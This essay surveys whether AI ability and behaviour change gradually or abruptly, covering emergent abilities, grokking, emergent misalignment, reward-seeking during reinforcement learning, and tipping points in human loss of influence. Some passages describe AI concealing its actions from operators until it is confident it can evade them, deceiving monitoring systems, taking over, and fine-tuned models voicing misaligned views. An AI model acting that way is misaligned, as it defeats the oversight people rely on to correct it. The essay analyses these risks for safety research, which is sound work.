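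Lewis and Laland simulated how this might begin. Each simulated group started with two simple traits and went through 5,000 events. In each event, the group invented a new trait, combined two old ones, modified one or lost one. They represented better copying as a lower chance that an event was a loss. Culture accumulated only when losses made up half of the events or fewer, and it was far richer at 40% than at 50%. The loss rate by itself explained 75% of the variation in how cumulative the cultures were, and the rate of combining traits by itself explained 30%. The rate of inventing new traits had no significant effect.

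The figure of one half follows largely from how Lewis and Laland set up their main simulation. Every event either adds a trait or removes one, so if losses are a share *r* of events, the number of traits changes on average by 1 − 2*r* per event, which is zero at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 0.4 a group gains about 1,000 traits over 5,000 events, and at 0.45 it would gain about 500. They tested only steps of 0.1, so the rise looks more abrupt than it probably is. A critical value does exist, since culture cannot build up if losses exceed gains, but where it lies in living species is unknown. Lewis and Laland note that nobody had measured how faithfully different species copy.

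In a single chain of learners, the expected length instead rises steeply as copying becomes more reliable. Ngo points out that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of the chain. The same formula applies to neutrons in a subcritical reactor.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) describes another feedback loop that may explain why our brains grew so large. Large brains use more energy but can hold more useful knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, the benefits of a brain that is better at learning it come to outweigh the extra energy it uses, and better brains allow still more knowledge to accumulate. This runaway growth happens only under narrow conditions, which include very faithful copying. It can also reverse, because a species that loses access to its knowledge can no longer support such large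 brains. If this is right, human brain growth was partly a result of culture, and comparing brain sizes overstates how much size itself explains the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

Laboratory experiments support the general idea. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes chains of volunteers who passed on designs for paper aeroplanes, hand axes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk, and in larger groups. But the line between humans and other animals isn't perfectly sharp. Pigeons that fly with experienced partners improve their routes over successive generations. According to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, many researchers count this as a simple form of cumulative culture.

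Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee that grows up in a human home doesn't learn algebra. But a modest difference between the brains may have made our ancestors better at learning from one another, and crossing the critical value then produced the rest of the difference in ability. This provides the mechanism that Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison lacked.

### Systems that start with human culture

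AI models have already crossed that threshold, which weakens the comparison. Developers train them on a large part of what people have written, and this gives them the largest benefit that our ancestors got from crossing the threshold. They can learn algebra, for example, without earlier generations of AI having to invent it. Developers can also copy a model's weights without error. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AIs had some knowledge of both from the start.

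AIs might still cross a related threshold. Much of what a model works out during a task is lost afterwards, unless the model leaves notes or its developer uses the results to train another model. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that something might "click" once AIs have better long-term memory and can learn continuously. The condition *pn* > 1 makes this suggestion more precise. If each new agent consults the notes of 1,000 randomly chosen earlier agents, a discovery can persist even if the agent has only slightly more than a one in 1,000 chance of learning it from any one set of notes that contains it.

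Keeping discoveries would then be easy, but keeping only the good ones would be harder. Lewis and Laland found that groups that rarely lost traits but often modified them ended up with many useless variants. A shared memory full of bad advice might make AI agents perform worse. Developers could test this by having successive groups of agents inherit notes while using the same underlying model, and measuring whether later groups perform better.

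### How often technologies jump

The history of technology gives another way to estimate the chance of a sudden change. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. A 2007 jump in computer chess, for instance, was worth slightly more than five years. When the page was written, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years across all technologies, and knew of several other likely cases. It concluded that no argument it had seen justified expecting such a jump in AI, but considered the question open.

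This count leaves out measures that start from zero. The first scooter of a new brand counts as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, but that jump is unimportant. A new ability that does matter, such as deceiving a company's monitoring system, might also start from zero, and we can infer little from the low base rate about how good the first version would be. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability should usually show up as a jump in some broader measure that people were already tracking.

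*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* examines why the exceptions happen. Guns started out worse than crossbows in several ways and improved over centuries. Powered flight arrived quickly, partly because so few people were working on it that one small team could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a chain reaction requires certain physical conditions, no matter how many people work on it. A huge number of people now work on AI, so a jump like the one in flight is unlikely. To expect a jump like the one in nuclear weapons, we would need to identify an equivalent of the chain reaction. AI that improves AI is the obvious candidate, but we can learn little from chimpanzees about how much improvement it would produce.

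Yudkowsky's examples include AlphaGo, the Go program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists expected. Both are good examples of surprises in a single field. Broad measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen more steadily, although the rise has recently sped up.

A faster pace is different from a jump in AI Impacts' sense. If progress doubles in speed, a model released three months after its predecessor brings six months of progress at the old rate, so it is only three months ahead of the trend. Getting ten years ahead would take ten years at the doubled speed. Such an acceleration can still be very dangerous, but it gives developers a series of intermediate models to examine.

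### Which arguments for risk need a jump

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their case depends on thresholds. They argue that AI will kill everyone if it keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us, whether that happens quickly or slowly. A threshold would change how long people can safely wait. If the last stage could be very short, waiting until AI is slightly better than humans at everything would leave too little time to respond.

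Some older arguments relied more heavily on a sudden jump in ability. In one, a single AI system becomes so much more capable than all others that it can take over before anyone reacts. In another, no system tries to deceive its developers until it can succeed, so they get no chance to learn from failed attempts. Both scenarios are more plausible if ability rises suddenly.

A large lead can also arise from rapid growth and secrecy, without a jump or a threshold in intelligence. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a scenario in which the leading company keeps its discoveries secret while AI speeds up its research. If innovation becomes fast enough, a six-month lead could equal between 15 and 150 years of progress at the speed of the Industrial Revolution.

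Several other dangers don't need even that. Criminals or dictators could misuse AI, it could make war between great powers more likely, and competition could push companies to give up things people value. Systems with slightly wrong goals could also gain influence gradually. Sceptics reply that people would then notice the faults and correct them while the systems were still weak. That is a reasonable hope, but people may notice a fault without knowing how to fix it, and a company may keep using a flawed system because it is profitable.

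The question matters more for choosing safety methods. One common proposal is to have trusted AI systems supervise slightly more capable ones, which then supervise the next generation. This works only if each step is small enough for the weaker system to catch the stronger one's mistakes. If ability jumped, the supervisor might be far too weak to do this, and developers would have to get the new system's goals right at the first attempt. If progress were gradual, developers could also test each model for deception and expect to find clumsy attempts before skilful ones.

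Even then, they might not see any clumsy attempts. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide from its operators 95% of what its actions mean. If it expects them to notice the rest, it has good reason to behave well and wait. Once it is very confident that it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its skill at concealment improved smoothly.

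## Abilities and behaviours that appear suddenly in language models

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans has only two data points, whereas developers can train language models at many sizes and test each one hundreds of times during training. In these tests, some abilities seem to be missing from small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones, and some behaviours seem to arrive within a few steps of a single training run.

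### The claim of 2022 and the reply of 2023

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

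GPT-3 performed at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and proposed trying another. This turned out to be wrong when Google trained PaLM, which scored above chance with the same basic design but about eight times as much compute.

Wei and colleagues took the idea of emergence from Anderson's "More Is Different" and called these changes phase transitions, but they defined a phase transition as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. This definition depends on what observers can predict, so an ability would stop qualifying once somebody found a way to predict it. They derived no critical size, and said that the size at which an ability appears isn't a fixed property of the ability. For example, MMLU scores rose above chance at 280 billion parameters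 in DeepMind's Gopher models but at 70 billion in its Chinchilla models. The Gopher series had no model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so even gradual improvement in that range would have looked like a jump.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. An addition problem usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, models got steadily closer to the right sequence of digits as their size increased, according to Quanta Magazine. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six of their tasks, the probability that models gave to the correct answer rose with size even while the official scores stayed near chance.

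*Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the sudden appearance of abilities with a score of the form *xⁿ*. The curve is smooth, but a few widely spaced points on it look like a jump.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing the task is *p*⁵⁰. The last column of this table gives the longest task the model would complete at least half the time.

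| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Longest task with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 692 steps |

This slope is steep. A 0.1% increase in *p* raises the chance of success by about 5%. This elasticity of 50 is the same at every value of *p*, so no value is special. Longer tasks make the curve steeper, but they also push the steep part closer to perfect accuracy. However long the task, the curve therefore has no critical value at any accuracy below 100%.

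Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggested in an article about the paper that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities. That doesn't follow. If breaking into a computer takes 50 correct steps, a model that gets 45 of them right fails, but a model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds more often than not.

A tester can also easily miss the lower part of the curve. If a model with 90% accuracy per step attempts the task 100 times, it has a 60% chance of never succeeding, in which case the tester may report that it lacks the ability. An attacker who makes 200 attempts with the same model has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

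A model can also get much better at long tasks without becoming more accurate on its first try at each step. Suppose its first-try accuracy stays at 90%, but it learns to notice and correct its own mistakes. If it corrects half of them, its effective accuracy rises to 95%, and its success rate on a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 8%. If it corrects nine in ten, its effective accuracy is 99% and its success rate is 61%. A developer who tracked only first-try accuracy would not see this improvement.

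Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is useful in practice because it suggests that the right measure can give warning of sudden gains. Someone who knew that accuracy per step had risen from 90% to 95%, and that the error rate was halving with each new model, could predict roughly when 50-step tasks would become feasible. But this prediction assumes that errors are independent, and real errors aren't. If a model can't do one of the 50 steps, its success rate stays at zero until it learns that step, however well it does the other 49.

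### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Scoring that requires a whole chain of correct steps can't explain every sudden jump in performance. Wei and colleagues pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick one option. Each question is still scored all or nothing, so a smoother measure might remove these jumps too.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting scores against *pre-training loss* instead of model size. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−2.2), or about 11%.

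"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters repeatedly during training on twelve sets of tasks. On eight of these, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores, which helps to explain why LLaMA-13B, a smaller model trained on more text, could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

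The bend at 2.2 remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the correct exam answer, which can change by any amount. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, started improving earlier. Du and colleagues discounted this because the Brier score also depends on how a model spreads its probability over the wrong answers. That seems fair, since a model can improve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without answering more questions correctly.

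This is the best evidence that scoring isn't the whole explanation, but it points to a bend rather than a jump. Du and colleagues call it a tipping point, but they don't identify a stable state that disappears there or derive the value of 2.2. That value also depends on the mixture of text and how it is split into tokens, both of which they held fixed. They suggest that the four sets of tasks are simply harder, which is plausible but doesn't explain why such different tasks should have the same threshold.

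*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) credits Lu and colleagues with another explanation, that the supposedly new abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and *in-context learning* (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). This leaves fewer surprises to explain, but we would still need to know how in-context learning develops.

Chance can also produce jumps. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues found in 2025 that models of the same size, trained in the same way from different random starting points, could end up with or without an ability. Suppose every training run ends with an accuracy of either 10% or 90%, and the chance of reaching 90% rises smoothly with model size, from 5% to 95%. The average over many runs then rises smoothly from 14% to 86%. But a company that trains only one model of each size will see a jump, at a size that depends partly on luck.

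In this example, only the probability of a good run changes smoothly, so a smoother score for each model wouldn't remove the jump. It would also be risky to conclude from one model's failure that models of that size are safe, because another run at the same size might turn out differently.

### A critical value from percolation

Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues proposed a mechanism that does have a critical value in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024). They trained small models on an artificial language whose sentences pair entities with properties. The training text contained only some of the valid pairs, and they wanted to know when a model would start handling pairs it had never seen.

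They compared this to *percolation*, in which water gets through porous rock once enough pores connect. In this analogy, *E* entities form one column and *K* properties form another, and a line joins each pair the model has learned. The model is assumed to be able to work out an unseen pair if a chain of lines connects the two items. For example, if cats and dogs share several properties, the model may infer that something it has read about cats could also be true of dogs.

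If each possible line is present with probability *p*, an entity has lines to about *pK* properties, and each of those has lines to about *pE* other entities. One entity therefore leads to about *p*²*EK* others, which is the feedback gain of the chain. When the gain is below one, the lines form many small islands. When it is above one, a single cluster connects a substantial share of all the items. The critical value of *p* is therefore

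$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}$$

There are *EK* possible pairs, so at the critical value the model has learned roughly √(*EK*) of them. With 1,000 entities and 4,000 properties, that is only 2,000 of four million pairs. With four times as many properties, the model would need twice as many pairs. Lubana and colleagues found that the ability appeared later in training when they increased the number of properties, and that the delay approximately followed this square-root rule.

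The ability still doesn't appear all at once. If there are equally many entities and properties, and each has an average of *c* lines, the share *s* of items in the large cluster satisfies *s* = 1 − *e*^(−*cs*). The same equation describes whether the descendants of one escaped AI copy die out. An unseen pair is within reach only if both of its items are in the cluster, so the share of unseen pairs within reach is about *s*². That share is zero up to *c* = 1, about 3% at 1.1, 34% at 1.5 and 63% at 2.

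The resulting curve is flat, then bends and climbs, much like the curves that Du and colleagues found. A similar shape doesn't prove a similar cause, and it is unclear what would count as the entities and properties in an exam question or a cyberattack. Percolation shows that a language model can have a learning threshold with a mechanism behind it. To predict when a commercial model will gain a dangerous ability, researchers would first have to work out which pieces of knowledge the ability connects.

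### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described a network that memorized its training examples but failed on new ones for a long time during training, then suddenly began to get them right. They called this *grokking*.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what was happening inside one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

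The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It represented each number by sines and cosines, combined them with the rules of trigonometry, and computed for every possible answer *c* a quantity of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

This is largest when *c* is the correct sum. Several other answers score almost as high, so the network added the results for five values of *k*, which made the correct answer stand out.

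Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could track how it had developed. They measured how well the network did with only the trigonometric part of its calculation, and how badly it did on its training examples without that part. Both measures changed gradually.

For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network mostly memorized the training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, it built up the trigonometric method, but the memorized answers still interfered on new sums. Training included a penalty on large weights, and over the next 4,600 passes this penalty removed the memorized part. The test results improved abruptly only during this removal, long after the method had begun to form.

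The jump was therefore a late sign of a gradual change, and can be explained without a critical value. But the example offers limited encouragement for safety, because Nanda and colleagues found their measures by analysing a tiny network that had already learned the task. A developer who wants early warning of deception in a large model has no finished example of the hidden mechanism to guide the search, and may not even know which ability is forming.

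### Emergent misalignment

Behaviour can also change unexpectedly. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small amount of training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of requests for programming help. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw.

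They then asked questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did, and neither did a version trained on secure code or one trained on the same flawed code with the requests changed so that the user asked for it for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly supply such code.

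Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the effect stronger and easier to study. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. They also produced it with a very small *adapter*, a set of extra weights that they trained while leaving the original model unchanged. In the simplest case, the adapter could push the model's internal activity in only one direction.

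That direction turned abruptly during training. To measure the turn, Turner and colleagues compared the adapter at one step with the adapter a few steps earlier and a few steps later. The cosine of the angle between the two differences is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes the result as a direction for misalignment that the model learns over a narrow window of steps. When Turner and colleagues amplified the adapter beyond its trained strength, the model's answers changed over the same window.

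Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, also in 2025, measured how much the whole distribution of a model's outputs changed from one part of training to the next, and had another language model rate the outputs for qualities such as alignment and verbosity. They too found a rapid transition, but it came later than the peak in the *gradient norm*, the size of the correction that training makes at each step. Alignment accounted for only part of the change in the outputs, so a large change doesn't by itself show that a model has become misaligned.

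### How sharp is the transition?

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* calls such transitions an established phenomenon, but a replication two months later makes that description seem premature. The paper also proposes a critical value for the transitions and predicts that behaviour changes some time after the gradient norm peaks, which would fit what Arnold and Lörch found. However, there is still no rigorous derivation for this kind of fine-tuning.

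In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order. Every 25 steps, they asked the model the usual eight questions 50 times each and had another model score the answers.

In a replication of emergent misalignment, the rate of bad answers rose sharply soon after the risky training began. In the first round of this training, the adapter's direction also turned suddenly, at about step 200. In later rounds it didn't, although the model's behaviour could still change. The gradient norm had only one clear peak, also at about step 200, which the researchers considered spurious. The turn that Turner and colleagues measured is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is becoming misaligned.

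Rao and colleagues at first found an even more abrupt and seemingly lasting recovery, but it was largely an effect of answer length. After only 40 examples of safe advice, the model was mostly aligned again, and it stayed aligned even when they repeated the risky training, which looked like hysteresis. However, the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

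Scoring misalignment raises the same problem as scoring addition. Rao and colleagues followed Turner and colleagues in counting an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100 and it was coherent enough. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the average falls steadily from 75 to 60 to 45. The share of answers below 30 would rise from 0.1% to 2.3% to 16%, so a steady decline in the average would look like a sudden onset of misalignment.

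The observed transitions may still be real. If the scores fall into two separate groups, moving the cut-off would make little difference. To find out, researchers could publish the full distribution of scores at each step and repeat the test with other cut-offs, such as 20 and 50. They should also test more often. At about eight examples per step, testing every 25 steps leaves some 200 examples between tests, so a change that takes 150 examples can look instantaneous.

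Researchers can explain the breadth of the effect better than its speed. Rao and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found internal features of models that correspond to misaligned characters, or "personas". One toxic persona was the best predictor of emergent misalignment, and changing the strength of such features made models more or less misaligned. If fine-tuning strengthens an existing persona, behaviour should change on many topics at once. The change needn't involve a critical value, because a persona can strengthen gradually.

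The broad change matters to a company that fine-tunes models even if it is gradual. A tester who checks only the quality of a model's financial advice could miss a change in how it answers questions about power or violence. But the company can't use a report that the model passed a "phase transition" at step 200 to work out how many bad examples are safe, because the step depends on the model, the data and the measure.

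### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader rewards some attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. This can make a trait more common even if nobody meant to reward it. For example, if careless reasoning occurs more often in rewarded answers, training can make the model reason carelessly more often.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use for traits in evolving populations. If *z* is the level of a trait in an answer and *w* is the relative weight that training gives the answer, scaled to average one, the average level of the trait changes by

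$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term, selection, is positive if answers with more of the trait earn more reward. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait within the answers themselves.

To isolate selection, the study trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked internal features partway through the network. It changed only the layers after that point, so the same text always produced the same features. Over 20 updates, the equation accurately accounted for changes in the features. A feature's initial correlation with reward tended to predict the direction of its change but not the size. The features levelled off while the model's answers were still improving.

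This result concerns small changes over a short period, but the equation shows where a critical value could come from. Suppose every update multiplies the odds that an answer has some trait by a constant *g*. The critical value is one, because the trait spreads if *g* is above one and dies out if *g* is below it. If the trait starts in one answer in 10,000 and *g* is 1.1, it stays below 1% for 48 updates, reaches half of all answers after 97 and reaches 99% after about 145. Somebody watching the percentage would see a sudden surge, although *g* stayed at 1.1 throughout and never crossed the critical value.

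Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general account. Their framework, *trait selection decomposition*, measures the training pressures that make traits more or less common, and they checked it in several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a reward and acts accordingly.

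A decomposition of this kind splits a change, whether slow or fast, into its causes, so it doesn't imply a critical amount of variety. To derive a threshold, we also need a theory of how a trait's advantage changes as the model learns.

In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, an AI can earn rewards either by reward-seeking or by learning separate skills for each *environment*, or training task. Reward-seeking is rare at first but more effective when it occurs. Each approach improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it, so the two compete. If the separate skills improve quickly, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it can spread. Adding environments favours reward-seeking if it carries over to other environments and the separate skills don't.

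The post defines *critical diversity* as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking, after training, exceeds a chosen level. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The level is stipulated, but the competition between approaches is driven by feedback, because the approach that the model uses more gets better, so the model uses it even more. With unlimited training in a single environment, one approach would eventually take over almost completely, and a critical boundary would separate the starting conditions that lead to each outcome. With limited training, the outcome would change steeply but smoothly across that boundary.

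The post warns against taking the details of its model seriously. Among other simplifications, the model assumes that practice at solving a task one way doesn't help with solving it the other way. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the disadvantages of reward-seeking, and that arithmetic also carries over to many environments without being a form of reward-seeking. The proposed test is to give small language models known differences in skill, train them on different numbers of environments, and see whether their behaviour follows the predicted curves.

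A similar test on a commercial model would have to begin while the trait was still rare. If one answer in 10,000 showed reward-seeking, a developer would need about a million answers to find a hundred examples. The developer would then have to check whether those examples earned more reward than the other answers.

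## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

People could lose control of their societies even if no AI system made a sudden leap in ability. Two papers develop this idea. Critics often group them together, but only one relies on a threshold.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have polluted public debate, and criminals can easily break into household devices. Civilisation survives all of this, but then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, people who no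 longer trust any source of news fail to organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a quieter process that needs no trigger. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of economic output for over a century. If AI did most of the work and made most of the decisions, institutions would lose a strong reason to look after people. People might stay comfortable but have little say, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI businesses could use more profitably.

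Kasirzadeh writes that accumulating risks eventually pass "critical thresholds", but she leaves their values for other work. Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points as an open research question. Their argument doesn't depend on a tipping point, because influence that declines steadily can still reach zero. People might also be unable to regain it if, by then, the state could stop any protest before it started.

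### The loops in the two accounts

Both papers rely heavily on loops in which a loss of human influence, or some other harm, leads to more of the same.

| Area | How the loop reinforces itself | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | People expect automation, so they invest less in training, which makes automation more attractive | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Business and politics | Companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and use their wealth to win favourable policies, which make them richer still | Kulveit and colleagues |
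| Social life | The more of it passes through AI, the more people miss by opting out | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Surveillance | Governments watch citizens more, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance | Kasirzadeh |
| Persuasion | People whom AI has manipulated once become easier to manipulate again | Kasirzadeh |
| Finance | Trading systems react to market signals and amplify the swings | Kasirzadeh |

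Kulveit and colleagues also give a small real-world example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved like a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then slip into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Companies noticed, and now usually adjust their models to prevent this.

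Attempts to protect people in one area can reduce their influence in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

A reinforcing loop doesn't have to run away, however. Suppose every point of influence that people lose in the economy causes them to lose 0.8 points in politics, and every point they lose in politics causes them to lose 0.9 in the economy. An initial loss of one point in the economy then leads to a further economic loss of 0.72 points. Because this feedback gain of 0.72 is below one, the total economic loss levels off at about 3.6 points, which is still a serious amplification. Neither paper estimates the gain of any of its loops.

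Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both papers use only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that would hold the process back. A society sliding toward catastrophe would presumably notice, argue and fight back. The objection is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and protest but argue that AI weakens them. A strike does an employer little harm if AI can do the strikers' work. Still, nobody has compared the strength of the two kinds of feedback, and the local opposition that has stopped some American data centre projects suggests that resistance isn't negligible yet.

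Jedlička also makes his own threshold claim, that the expectation of advanced AI could cause a social rupture before the technology arrives. He models this on a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The mechanism is real, but he doesn't derive a level of expectation at which the rupture would start.

### How a stable state disappears

The word "tipping point" comes with some mathematics that is worth seeing in its simplest form:

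$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a + x - x^3$$

Here *x* is the state of a system, *dx/dt* is how fast it changes, and *a* is outside pressure. For institutions, a low *x* means that they respond to people, a high *x* means that they don't, and *a* is the pressure from AI adoption. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that any society follows this equation. The term *x* represents a reinforcing loop, which pushes the system further in whichever direction it has already moved. The term −*x*³ pushes in the opposite direction and is the stronger of the two once *x* goes beyond 1 or −1.

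When *a* is zero, the system can rest at −1, 0 or 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, like valleys, because the system returns to them after a small nudge. The state at 0 is like the top of the hill between them. As *a* rises, the low valley and the hilltop move toward each other until they meet and vanish, which mathematicians call a *fold*. A resting state satisfies *a* = *x*³ − *x*. On the low side, the largest *a* for which this has a solution is where the slope, 3*x*² − 1, is zero. That happens at *x* = −1/√3, or about −0.577, so the critical value is

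$$a_c = \frac{2}{3\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.385$$

| Pressure *a* | Low state | Upward shock needed to tip it | Speed of recovery from a small nudge | High state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | None | – | – | 1.16 |

Between *a* = 0 and *a* = 0.38, the low state moves only from −1 to −0.63. When *a* reaches 0.39, that state disappears and the system climbs to 1.16. Lowering *a* to 0.38 again doesn't return the system to the low state, because the high state still exists there. Even at *a* = 0, *x* would stay at 1. The system returns only when *a* falls to about −0.385, where the high state disappears. This is hysteresis, and for institutions it would mean that removing the pressure wasn't enough to reverse the change and that somebody would have to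 push hard in the other direction.

The third column makes Kasirzadeh's hypothesis precise. As pressure builds, the system seems to change little, but the shock needed to tip it shrinks from 1.00 to 0.11. A disturbance that society would once have absorbed could then cause a collapse.

The equation also shows why a list of loops isn't enough. Suppose that *x* would fade by itself and that a loop with feedback gain *k* keeps it going:

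$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - x + kx - x^3$$

With *k* = 2, this is the original equation. If *k* is one or less, each value of *a* has only one stable state, so *x* changes smoothly and returns to its earlier value if *a* does. A tipping point of this type therefore requires reinforcing loops whose combined gain is above one in at least part of the range.

The system also takes time to tip after *a* passes the critical value. If *a* is 0.001 above it, *x* takes about 73 units of time to rise from −1 to 0, compared with about 5 units if *a* is 0.1 above it. If the pressure drops again soon enough, the system returns to its low state. *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) makes this point about global warming, where the length of an overshoot matters as well as its size.

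### Lakes that turn murky

Shallow lakes are the standard real example. Underwater plants keep the water clear by holding down the mud and sheltering tiny animals that eat algae. Clear water lets in the light the plants need. Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds the algae, and if they make the water too murky, the plants die and the wind stirs up the mud. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost most of its plants this way around 1970. They recovered only in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared.

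Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2011 that they had deliberately caused a shift in the food web of a deeper American lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake at first. Over three years, the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat small fish, while they monitored a neighbouring lake that they left alone. The amount of algae showed signs of instability more than a year before the food web had finished changing. It varied more widely and recovered more slowly from disturbances.

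This happens because the system recovers from a nudge about a tenth as fast at *a* = 0.38 as at *a* = 0 (fourth column of the table), so the effects of disturbances accumulate. But slow recovery doesn't prove that a tipping point is near. In the equation with gain *k*, a system with *k* = 0.9 and no outside pressure recovers even more slowly, at a rate of 0.1, and has no tipping point. Carpenter and colleagues could interpret the signs because they already understood how the food web worked and had a second lake for comparison.

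### A critical value by assumption

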